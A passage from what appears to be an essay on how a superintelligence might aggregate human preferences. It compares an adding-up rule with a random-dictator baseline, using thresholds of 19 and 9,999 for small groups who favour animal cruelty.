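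The number 19, which is 95 people divided by 5, appears under two rules with almost opposite meanings. When the machine adds up preferences and the 95 each value protection at 1, each opponent has to care more than 19 times as much as each supporter to prevail. Under the random-dictator baseline, cruelty must be more than 19 times as bad for the 95 as protection is good, regardless of how much the five enjoy cruelty.

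For a group of one in 10,000, both thresholds rise to 9,999. Under the adding-up rule, this makes the group almost harmless, since its members would have to want animals to suffer thousands of times as strongly as other people wanted to protect them. The threshold is much less reassuring under the random-dictator baseline. A superintelligence might well be able to devise a cruelty that animal lovers found 9,999 times as bad as protection was good, and the group could then extract an end to all protection without caring any more than it did before.
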